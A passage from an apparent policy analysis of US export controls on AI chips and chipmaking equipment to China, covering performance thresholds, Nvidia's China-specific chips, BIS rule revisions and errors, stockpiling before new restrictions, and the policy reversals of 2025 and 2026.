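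The A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, was almost exactly at both thresholds. Nvidia, its designer, rated it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it introduced the H800, a Chinese version of the newer H100. The H800 kept a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Nvidia could legally sell both chips without a licence because neither met the link-speed condition, and it was open about the changes.

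Restricting link speed was reasonable because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave processors idle. But 400 gigabytes per second is still fast, and engineers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data. BIS concluded in 2023 that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones.

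### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 update dropped the link-speed condition. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the processing score, defined it more carefully and renamed it *total processing performance*:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

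The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The definition excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

The second measure, *performance density*, was new. It is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the more advanced, non-planar type of transistor. For the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, it is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.0.

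BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a total processing performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0 because the area would shrink by the same factor. The 2023 rule restricts any data centre chip with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would still need licences. Four equal chips would each have a performance of 1,248 and avoid the restriction, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

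For data centre chips bound for China, the lines were as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
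| All others | | None under this entry |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, were exempt if their processing speed was below 4,800 and needed only the notice if it was higher. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, called the notice tier a "gray zone" for chips that passed the technical test but defeated the test's purpose. It named the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 as the main targets, but the A800 and H800 fell into the strictest tier because their processing speed had always been above 4,800.

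### The H20

Within weeks of the update, reports appeared of a new Nvidia chip for China, the H20, which needed neither a licence nor notice. Its published speed is 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368. That is 1.3% below 2,400, where the notice tier begins for low-density chips. Chips with a performance of 1,600 or more start to need notice at a density of 3.2, but the H20's area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9.

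| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Restricted by 2022 rule | Restricted by 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 had about 15% of the H800's processing performance, so the update lowered the processing performance of the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. But the update also removed the link-speed condition, which let Nvidia restore the links to the full 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100 had. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a trained model is answering users, but neither of the two measures in the 2023 rule included memory.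 MTOPS had been misleading for the same reason.

In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could do AI with it, she would control it the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months later. The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, but only when sold separately, not when packaged with a processor. Chinese chipmakers lost a part they needed, while the H20, which contains the same type of memory, remained on sale. Chip designers learn from such a long delay that it is safe to work close to the line.

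### What the 2023 update achieved

In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other newly restricted destinations had brought in about 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue in recent quarters. Applied to the latest quarter's $14.5 billion, that share implies sales of roughly $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. The total includes other countries and other products, so it is best treated as only a rough upper limit on A800 and H800 sales to China. It still suggests that each quarter's delay in revising the rules let through a great deal of computing power.

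The update also had no effect on chips already delivered. In December 2024, fourteen months after the government restricted the H800, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, which performed close to the leading American models of the time. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In the model from the first section, each revision resets the loss from an outdated rule to zero. That is too optimistic for durable goods, because those sold before a revision keep working for years.

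BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The update therefore extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to shipments to other countries from which chips might be passed on. CSIS counted 43 additional countries and cited Kyrgyzstan, whose small chip trade had suddenly grown. BIS would generally approve licences for most of these countries, so the main benefit was a record of where the chips went.

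Writing soon after the release, CSIS expected the new thresholds to cover far more chips but affect few companies. It thought the lasting effect would depend on whether Chinese firms could make advanced chips efficiently and in volume. Huawei had just revealed that it could make a seven-nanometre chip, but not at what cost. This was an informed judgement of the rule's design, made before there were results to measure. Later evidence doesn't isolate the update's effect, because limits on chipmaking tools, the blacklist and China's subsidies were changing at the same time.

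Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips over the internet from data centres abroad, without importing anything. When a commenter pointed out this gap, BIS replied that it shared the concern. It did not close the gap in the 2023 rule, but asked for further comments on what to do.

### The burden on exporters

The 2022 rule fills about 30 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In 2023 BIS split the subject between two rules, and the one on chips fills about 60 pages by itself. BIS uses about a quarter of those pages to answer public comments on the 2022 rule. It received 43 relevant comments, many of which raised questions about what the 2022 text meant, and sorted them into 78 topics.

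Commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule measured operations per second without defining an operation, and that the industry had no agreed definition. The definition could decide whether a chip was legal to sell. For example, counting each multiply-and-add step as one operation instead of two would halve the A100's score to 2,496. BIS agreed that the text was ambiguous and considered publishing a guide to the calculation, but decided that a simpler rule would be better.

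Other complaints were about classification codes. Every controlled product has a code, which exporters' software uses to determine whether a shipment needs a licence. The 2022 rule created codes for AI chips and for computers containing them, but it also covered products "identified elsewhere" on the control list that reached the same performance. A server with encryption features, for instance, could keep its ordinary encryption code but now need a licence for China because of the chip inside, and nothing in the code would alert the company's shipping system. Commenters called this unprecedented and warned of mistakes.

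BIS accepted the point and added a subentry ending in ".z" to nine existing codes. The encryption code 5A002, for example, gained 5A002.z for products that contained or matched a restricted chip. No code had used the letter before, so the new entries were easy to find. But other regulations referred to the nine codes, and BIS had to check that the new subentries did not accidentally change what those references meant. The resulting edits affected the rules on encryption, the sanctions on Russia, and the permissions that two chip companies held for their operations in China. BIS conceded that the revision looked extensive, but most of the edits were meant to leave the scope of the controls unchanged. Exporters then had to reclassify their stock and print the new codes on invoices. The ".z" entries made the rule easier to follow, but companies that had built their own workarounds in 2022 had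 to adapt a second time.

Commenters worried most about firms without specialist lawyers. One said that small companies, and even large foreign ones, would either break the rule without knowing it or "over-comply" by refusing legal sales. Another estimated that companies would have to mark or analyse tens of millions of parts, programs and technologies. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but said that one of its two aims in revising it was to reduce complexity.

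The official estimates of the burden are small because they count little besides paperwork, leaving out legal advice, reclassification and lost sales. In 2022 BIS expected 1,700 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 830 hours, which is less than half a year's work for one person. In 2023 it added 3,000 notices a year and 950 hours to its estimate. BIS received fewer applications in the first year than it had predicted, but the burden was not necessarily lighter, because a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

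### Mistakes and BIS's capacity

The 2022 rule took effect before outsiders could check it, and some of its errors lasted a year. One provision applied a control on certain computer technology to every country except Canada, although the rule was aimed at China. BIS confirmed in October 2023 that it had not intended this and removed the control.

The corrected version had errors of its own. In reply to a question about the link-speed condition, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter in the revised" entry for AI chips. But the legal text of the entry contains no such condition, and both CSIS and the law firm Baker McKenzie reported its removal. In another reply, BIS wrote that stand-alone data storage equipment was not a component of a computer, then in the next sentence that it counted as a "component" under the same provision. An exporter who relied on these explanations could have reached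 the wrong answer on either point. In April 2024, less than six months after this yearly revision, BIS published a third round of changes to correct "inadvertent errors" in both October 2023 rules, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

BIS, which was doing this work, was a small agency. Raimondo complained in December 2023 that its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. With that it had to write the rules, decide on licences and investigate smuggling for all US exports that could have military uses. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) that it now understood why the team that writes BIS's regulations had been so hard to reach for two weeks, and that it expected "total chaos for a while". A commenter later told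 BIS that the agency had not seemed ready to advise the public on its own rule soon after publishing it. BIS replied that it had held a public briefing, trained its staff and published answers to common questions.

Revisions also create ongoing work after they are drafted. If BIS and the other agencies received 3,000 notices a year and took 25 days to review each one, they would have about 200 open at any time.

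Exporters had more time to prepare in 2023. BIS released the texts of its new rules on 17 October, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules* (2023) reported, and most of the chip rule took effect on 17 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2023) announced a public briefing for 6 November, eleven days before most of the chip rule took effect.

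### Regular updates or a stable line

Officials defended regular revision because both the technology and the methods of evasion kept changing. BIS wrote that it would review the controls continually and that their numerical limits might need re-evaluation over time. CSIS understood that the government planned to update them every year. BIS also had new information from intelligence agencies, talks with allies and a year of enforcement. Without revision, the 2022 limits would have allowed H800 sales to China indefinitely.

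Few of the exporters' comments asked BIS to leave the rule unchanged. One asked for regular reviews, because the law requires BIS to keep checking that its controls do not harm American technological leadership. Exporters mainly wanted consultation before publication, longer notice and text that their existing systems could handle. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

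Exporters' strongest argument for stable rules is that revisions can devalue their investments. Designing a chip is expensive, and Nvidia's work on the A800 and H800 lost most of its value in China after about a year. Foreign manufacturers face a similar risk if they use American technology, because the US rules can then apply to products they make abroad. One commenter warned that these manufacturers would respond by designing products without American content. BIS declined to narrow the rule but said that it would watch for this. If many manufacturers do this, frequent revision will weaken the controls, which reach foreign products largely because those products depend on American technology.

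However, Nvidia chose to design chips as close to the legal limit as it could. It could expect the government to object to a chip that kept all of the H100's processing speed for AI, and a regulator that protected such investments would reward evasion. A company that had to reclassify an unrelated product twice has a stronger complaint.

### Would a better first rule have needed fewer revisions?

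The government could have restricted the A800 and H800 from the start by leaving out the link-speed condition, since both chips exceeded the 2022 processing threshold. It may not have needed a year of experience to discover this. When a rule applies only to chips that meet two conditions, designers can avoid it by failing whichever condition is easier to fail, and they could lower the link speed without changing the processor.

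But the link-speed condition had the benefit of keeping gaming chips out of the rule, since they can be fast but don't need fast links to one another. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a total processing performance of about 5,300 and would have needed a licence for China in 2022 without the condition. When BIS dropped the condition a year later, it had to write the data centre exemption and the notice procedure for such products. Even then, the RTX 4090 was over the 4,800 threshold, and Nvidia soon released a version for China with a score of about 4,700.

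The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, before the 2022 rule. It worked with them much more closely afterwards, when it rewrote the definition of processing performance. BIS could have done some of that work before publishing the rule. The committees can meet in closed session, so they could have tested a draft without publicly warning buyers. Their members might work for the companies that would later design around the rule, but those companies could do so within weeks of publication anyway. More checking would probably have caught the undefined "operation", the codes that shipping software could not read and the accidental worldwide control. Public comments on the 2022 rule closed on 1 February 2023, according to the BIS docket, and the revision came eight and a half months later. Many companies therefore spent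 most of a year working with text that BIS later admitted was unclear.

No amount of checking would have prevented the H20. If BIS had issued the 2023 thresholds in October 2022, the A800 and H800 would never have existed, but Nvidia could have started work on something like the H20 a year earlier. Chipmakers can design to any published threshold, and the best chip just under it will usually be good enough to sell.

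In 2023, BIS asked for comments on an alternative that would restrict how chips could be used instead of how fast they were. It would exempt chips that could work together in groups of, for example, 256 but could send almost no data outside the group. The suggested limit was 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction, enforced by tamper-resistant hardware. Customers could then train small and medium models but not the largest ones. Like the 2022 condition on link speed, the proposal would limit data transfer, but to a far lower rate. Such a limit might last longer than a threshold on chip speed because faster processors would not make it obsolete, though better methods of training across slow connections could.

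BIS could also set the limit well below the performance of the products it wants to stop, as it did with memory in December 2024. The new limit covered every type of high-bandwidth memory then in production, so manufacturers could not avoid it by slightly changing an existing design. A similarly low limit for processors would have covered the H20, and BIS would not have had to revise the rule. It would also have covered more chips of little military use, including many that the data centre exemption was meant to protect.

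## Stockpiling before chip controls changed

When exporters asked for longer notice of new chip rules, BIS answered that Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile. Chinese companies did buy early before several US and allied restrictions, and in the best-documented case their purchases delayed a control's effect by about a year. It is harder to tell how much of the buying was stockpiling and whether frequent revision caused more stockpiling than a single ban would have.

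### When early buying pays

Early buying ties up cash, takes storage space and leaves the buyer with older goods when better ones come out. The buyer has to weigh these drawbacks against the chance of losing supply and the harm of doing without.

Suppose a company pays 100 for a chip, and each month in storage costs it 3, mostly because newer chips make the old one less valuable. If a ban cuts off supply, the company must use a domestic chip that is worth 60 less to it. It sees an even chance of a ban on a certain date. A chip bought for use t months after that date costs 3t to hold and saves 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Early buying therefore pays for every chip the company will need in the first ten months after the date. In general:

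months of supply worth holding = (chance of a ban × loss without the product) / monthly cost of holding it

If a leak raises the chance of a ban to 90%, the ten months increase to 18. If the product instead goes out of date so fast that holding it costs 6 a month, the ten months fall to five.

The supplier must also be able to deliver. If it delivers three times what a company normally uses each month, the company needs five months to build a ten-month stock, because it still uses a third of each delivery. When a ban takes effect at once, buyers have only what they already hold. Buyers can anticipate a change without official notice, from press leaks, public drafts, slow talks between allied governments, or a habit of revising the rules every autumn.

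Regularly revising the rules gives buyers a reason to stockpile products just below the current limit, because those are likely to be restricted next. Buyers would have no such reason after a single ban that everyone believed to be final. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of stockpiling with chipmaking equipment in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. In their view, US controls arrive on an announced schedule and buyers can usually guess what will be in them.

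### Huawei before September 2020

In May 2020 the US government barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. A savings clause allowed orders placed before 15 May to ship until 14 September, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips*. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September, as TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* confirms.

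The clause blocked new orders, but Huawei had started stockpiling early. TSMC began raising output of Huawei's base-station chips in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the cut-off, enough to supply Chinese mobile networks through at least 2021, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020). In March 2021 Huawei's chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had spent a lot of cash building up two years of inventory, according to Cha's *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"*.

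Fortune (2021) blames the rush to stockpile for a 61.5% fall in Huawei's cash flow in 2020, to $5.4 billion, which implies a drop of about $8.6 billion. Hu said the stock was enough for corporate customers, while growth in consumer sales, which include phones, slowed to 3.3%. This difference fits the formula, since a base station stays in service for years and a phone maker needs large numbers of new chips for every model.

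### Chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2024

Chip factories buy most of their machines from five companies: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The US restricted sales of advanced machines to China in October 2022, then pressed its allies to do the same. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023. The Dutch government announced its own in June 2023, and they took full effect on 1 January 2024. The US tightened its rules again in October 2023 and December 2024.

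Chinese customs data show a surge in imports of chip-making equipment in the second half of 2023. The January to July figures below come from Mobile World Live. The other figures are the annual totals minus the January to July figures. The annual totals are based on Tsui (2024), *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*, which reports that imports rose 14% to almost $40 billion in 2023.

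| Period | Imports of chipmaking equipment | Same period a year earlier | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2023 | $18 billion | $21.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| August to December 2023 | about $22 billion | about $13 billion | $4.4 billion |
| January to July 2024 | $25.9 billion | $18 billion | $3.7 billion |

Cao reported that imports were $4.3 billion in October 2023, the month of the US update, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. In *China Ramps Up Semiconductor Imports Ahead of Export Restrictions*, AleksandarK reported that imports rose 70% to nearly $5 billion in June and July, just before the allied rules. This second count probably covers fewer kinds of machine, because its 2022 figure is too low to be consistent with the table.

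A general boom can't explain the surge. China's total imports fell 5.5% in 2023, according to Evertiq's *China spent $40bn on chip gear in 2023 to avoid US sanctions*. The chip industry's worldwide capital spending fell 9.8% in the first half of 2024, according to figures cited by Mobile World Live. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed the jump in Dutch exports to Chinese companies buying ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

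Imports did not collapse after the Dutch deadline, though. China imported 32 Dutch lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, in January and February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket* reports that this was 256% more than a year earlier and 44.8% less than in the previous quarter. If the previous quarter's figure covers a full three months, imports fell only from about 19 machines a month to 16.

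ASML's immersion machines use deep ultraviolet light and can make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch rules covered the three best models but not the older NXT:1980i, which can still make seven-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data the committee obtained from all five toolmakers. It shows that buyers moved to older models. Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two of the newly restricted models fell to zero. Across all five companies, sales to China reached $38 billion in the 2024 financial year, up 66% from 2022.

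Because allied rules differed, each US revision gave buyers of Dutch and Japanese machines advance notice. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often follow a US rule six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. According to the committee's data, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already on US restricted lists fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled.

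By 2026 China had accumulated a large stock of lithography machines. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports an estimate that 270 of China's ASML machines can make seven-nanometre chips. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough lithography machines for three years of expansion, according to *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (自由時報, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The three-year figure is better evidence of stockpiling, because a count of machines includes those already in use.

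Stockpiling one type of machine also helps little without the others. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, bought immersion machines ahead of the Dutch rules, and by late 2024 it had enough to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month. Yet it was making only about 20,000 seven-nanometre wafers, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers, which the US had restricted earlier.

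### High-bandwidth memory before December 2024

The clearest case of stockpiling involved high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package in stacks alongside an AI processor. Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies began stockpiling Samsung's memory early in 2024, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's sales of it in the first half of the year, according to Asia Economy's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*. In August, Bloomberg reported a leaked US plan to restrict the memory. BIS announced the restrictions on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December.

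Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Purchases from other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values those 7 million at over $1 billion. These estimates come from one research firm, which also describes the rush as lasting a quarter, so the one-month figure may be too precise. Samsung had failed to sell this memory to the main Western chip designers, which helps explain how it could supply so much so quickly.

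Asia Times noted that most buyers wanted HBM2E, a type of memory two generations behind the best. Companies that could not buy the newest AI chips had no use for the newest memory either, so HBM2E was still valuable to them.

At Huawei's estimated 2025 output, the final 7 million memory stacks would last between 11 and 14 months. Patel and colleagues put that output at 805,000 Ascend AI chips, including 653,000 of the top model, the 910C. A 910C uses eight stacks and contains two of the processors found in the older 910B. Counting each of the other 152,000 chips as half a 910C gives the equivalent of 729,000 of the 910C, which need 5.8 million stacks a year. CSIS's industry sources said that about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging. If the memory in the failed chips is lost, the yearly need rises to 7.8 million stacks.

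Other estimates are close to this. CSIS's sources said Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's worth, and Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory around the end of 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because much of the information comes from the same small industry.

The largest uncertainty is how many chips Huawei made. US officials thought it could produce no more than 200,000 in 2025. At that rate, the 7 million stacks would last more than three years, even with the packaging losses. But if Huawei made that few chips with plenty of memory stockpiled, something else was limiting its output, and an earlier memory ban would have made less difference.

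The control was late but still useful. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory. AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese memory would be enough for about 600,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, but called its estimate highly uncertain. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in a 2026 report that CXMT had still not reached mass production. The stockpile gave CXMT an extra year to reach it. If CXMT had succeeded in that year, the ban might never have reduced Huawei's output.

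### H20 orders before April 2025

Chinese companies, led by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* compares this with Nvidia's average revenue from China of about $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous year. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei gave a lower estimate of more than $12 billion, and its sources said buyers had expected a restriction since 2024. In April, the US began requiring a licence for the H20.

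Demand for DeepSeek's AI model, rather than stockpiling, could plausibly explain the orders. DeepSeek released the popular model in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported in February that companies were rushing to buy H20s to run it. Both motives would have raised orders in the same weeks, so we can't separate them using the total alone. It would help to know whether buyers installed the chips at once or stored them, and whether rental prices for similar chips rose outside China, since demand for DeepSeek's model should have raised those prices but fear of an import ban should not.

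Many of the orders came too late. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion. At that price, $16 billion would buy 1.3 million chips, more than that year's total shipments. Zafar reports in *Chinese Tech Giants Ordered More Than $12 Billion Of NVIDIA's H20* that billions of dollars' worth reached China before the cut-off, but not the full amount ordered. Buyers had guessed that a restriction was coming but did not know the date, so, unlike memory buyers four months earlier, they could not ensure delivery in time.

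### Stockpiling, growth and repeated revision

Some of this buying would have happened without any controls. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out, and new factories need machines. Broad trade figures don't separate stockpiling from this other buying. China's imports of all chips rose 10.4% to $385 billion in 2024, according to the South China Morning Post, but most of those chips were ordinary ones that nobody expected the US to restrict.

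Comparing more and less threatened products is more useful. China's share of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Its share of "dry" machines, an older type less threatened by controls, also rose, from 36% to 64%. If the immersion share had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached about 46%. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the rise in the immersion share came from something other than ordinary growth. The true figure could be higher, because buyers may have hoarded dry machines as well. It could also be lower, because some buyers were replacing models they could no longer get, and both shares depend on how many machines the rest of the world bought.

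Sales after a deadline are also evidence of whether buyers stockpiled, because a buyer who has stocked up should buy less for a while. China supplied 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024 but only 24% in the first quarter of 2025. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) gives 41% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, perhaps because it leaves out servicing. Both sets of figures show a fall, but a smaller one than there would have been if most earlier purchases had gone into storage. The best data would be monthly deliveries of each model, matched with records of when factories started using the machines. Toolmakers have the delivery data, and the House committee has shown that Congress can get much of it from them.

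CXMT's purchases are the best evidence that repeated revision, and not just restriction itself, caused some of the stockpiling. Patel and colleagues write that the company expected to be put on the US trade blacklist and bought years' worth of tools in 2024. The December 2024 additions then left it out. No announced ban applied to CXMT, so only the expectation of another round can explain its stockpiling. Companies not yet on the list also bought heavily. Lam Research's sales to Chinese companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and most of the 2024 total came from companies not yet listed when they bought. The committee suspects that some were buying on behalf of companies listed earlier.

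A single early ban left China with no stock of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns. The US persuaded the Dutch government to block their export to China in 2019, before ASML had delivered any. The House committee concludes that controls worked where governments applied them "early and broadly". But only ASML made these machines, and the ban interrupted no existing trade. A total ban on the older machines, announced a few months ahead, might have set off a bigger rush to buy than any of the partial bans did. The data do not show how much larger or smaller total purchases would have been.

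### How much notice to give

CSIS is scathing about the memory rule, writing that after months of internal debate about whether to surprise China, the US government settled on "attacking without the surprise". The day after the announcement, *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) was already discussing whether stockpiling had made the new rules partly obsolete. The case for surprise is strong for memory, because a sudden ban would have brought the control's effect forward by about a year, at a cost to Samsung of perhaps $1 billion in lawful sales.

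The case for short notice is weaker when rules affect many exporters. BIS gave very little notice of its October 2022 chip controls, and companies with nothing to do with Chinese AI spent about a year coping with drafting mistakes in the rules. Unpredictable rules may also push foreign manufacturers away from American parts.

Surprise also becomes less effective once buyers expect it. If a ban could come on any day, a cautious company will keep a reserve at all times, as Huawei was doing well before May 2020. In the earlier example, a company that uses 100 worth of chips a month and always holds ten months' supply pays 30 a month to keep it, which permanently adds 30% to its chip costs. A company that knows the date pays less because it can put off most of its early buying until the last few months. Surprise therefore reduces stockpiling mainly by making it more expensive, and a company that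 would suffer badly without the product may still pay.

Governments could also give notice but limit how much buyers can import before the new rule takes effect. Samsung sent at most 4.4 million stacks between January and November 2024, an average of 400,000 a month. If BIS had capped December's sales at that rate, about 6.6 million stacks would have stayed out of China, and regular customers would still have had a month to adjust. A cap needs reliable sales records and a supplier that will obey it. A December cap would also have come too late to stop the buying that followed the August leak.

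The US may be unable to restrict chipmaking equipment entirely by surprise. If it acts alone and without warning, Dutch and Japanese companies can keep selling, but if it waits for its allies to agree, the talks give buyers notice. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would require the government to seek matching restrictions from allies first and to act alone only on what remained uncovered. In July 2026 Congress moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to its annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The reports of CXMT's and YMTC's three-year supply of lithography machines came out less than two months later. The companies may have started buying long before, but the prospect of new controls gave them good reason to continue.

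## Reversals in US chip policy in 2025 and 2026

The main US chip rules of 2022 to 2024 all tightened controls on China, so companies could at least guess the direction of the next one. From 2025 they could not, because within 22 months the government dropped a worldwide chip rule two days before companies had to comply with it, restricted one Nvidia chip and then allowed a much faster one, and suspended a rule on foreign subsidiaries six weeks after issuing it.

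| Date | Action | Effect on exporters |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July and August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 for a share of revenue | Looser |
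| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates rule extends blacklists to companies' subsidiaries | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS starts to consider H200 sales to China case by case | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS says Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences | None, according to BIS |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the affiliates suspension by two months | Looser |
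| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access and five more countries; AI Diffusion Rule formally rescinded | Mostly tighter |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that depended on how much the US government trusted the destination. It also controlled the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced AI models. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

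On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and BIS did not issue the regulation needed to repeal it until November 2026, 18 months later.

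GAO, the auditor that had criticised the supercomputer limits, examined the press release at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. In one version of the press release, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO it meant that it was starting a rulemaking, but it had taken none of the formal steps. GAO also decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department maintained that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion.

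Exporters therefore did not know whether the government might later penalise them for ignoring the rule. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case, so a sale made in June 2025 could still lead to one in 2030, under a different president. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably cite the press release in their defence, but that would protect them less than a repeal of the rule.

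Companies also didn't know which parts of the rule would survive, so even one that correctly predicted the rescission could have been wrong about what would remain. The rule contained permissions as well as restrictions, and some of its text repeated older BIS guidance. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a "lack of clarity" about those parts from May 2025 onwards. When BIS finally rescinded the rule, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

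No one could say what the replacement for the January 2025 rule would contain. Under that rule, a non-American investor planning a data centre in Malaysia would have needed a licence for the chips. That requirement ended in May 2025 and has applied again since November 2026. Large data centres can take two years or more to plan and build, so the requirement could have changed twice during one project.

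Dropping the rule before the compliance date saved companies from preparing for requirements the government no longer wanted, but the long delay afterwards was avoidable. When the White House decided in November 2025 to suspend the affiliates rule, BIS formally suspended it nine days after the announcement. A similar suspension in May 2025 would have removed most of the legal risk while officials worked on a replacement.

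### Chinese-owned companies outside China

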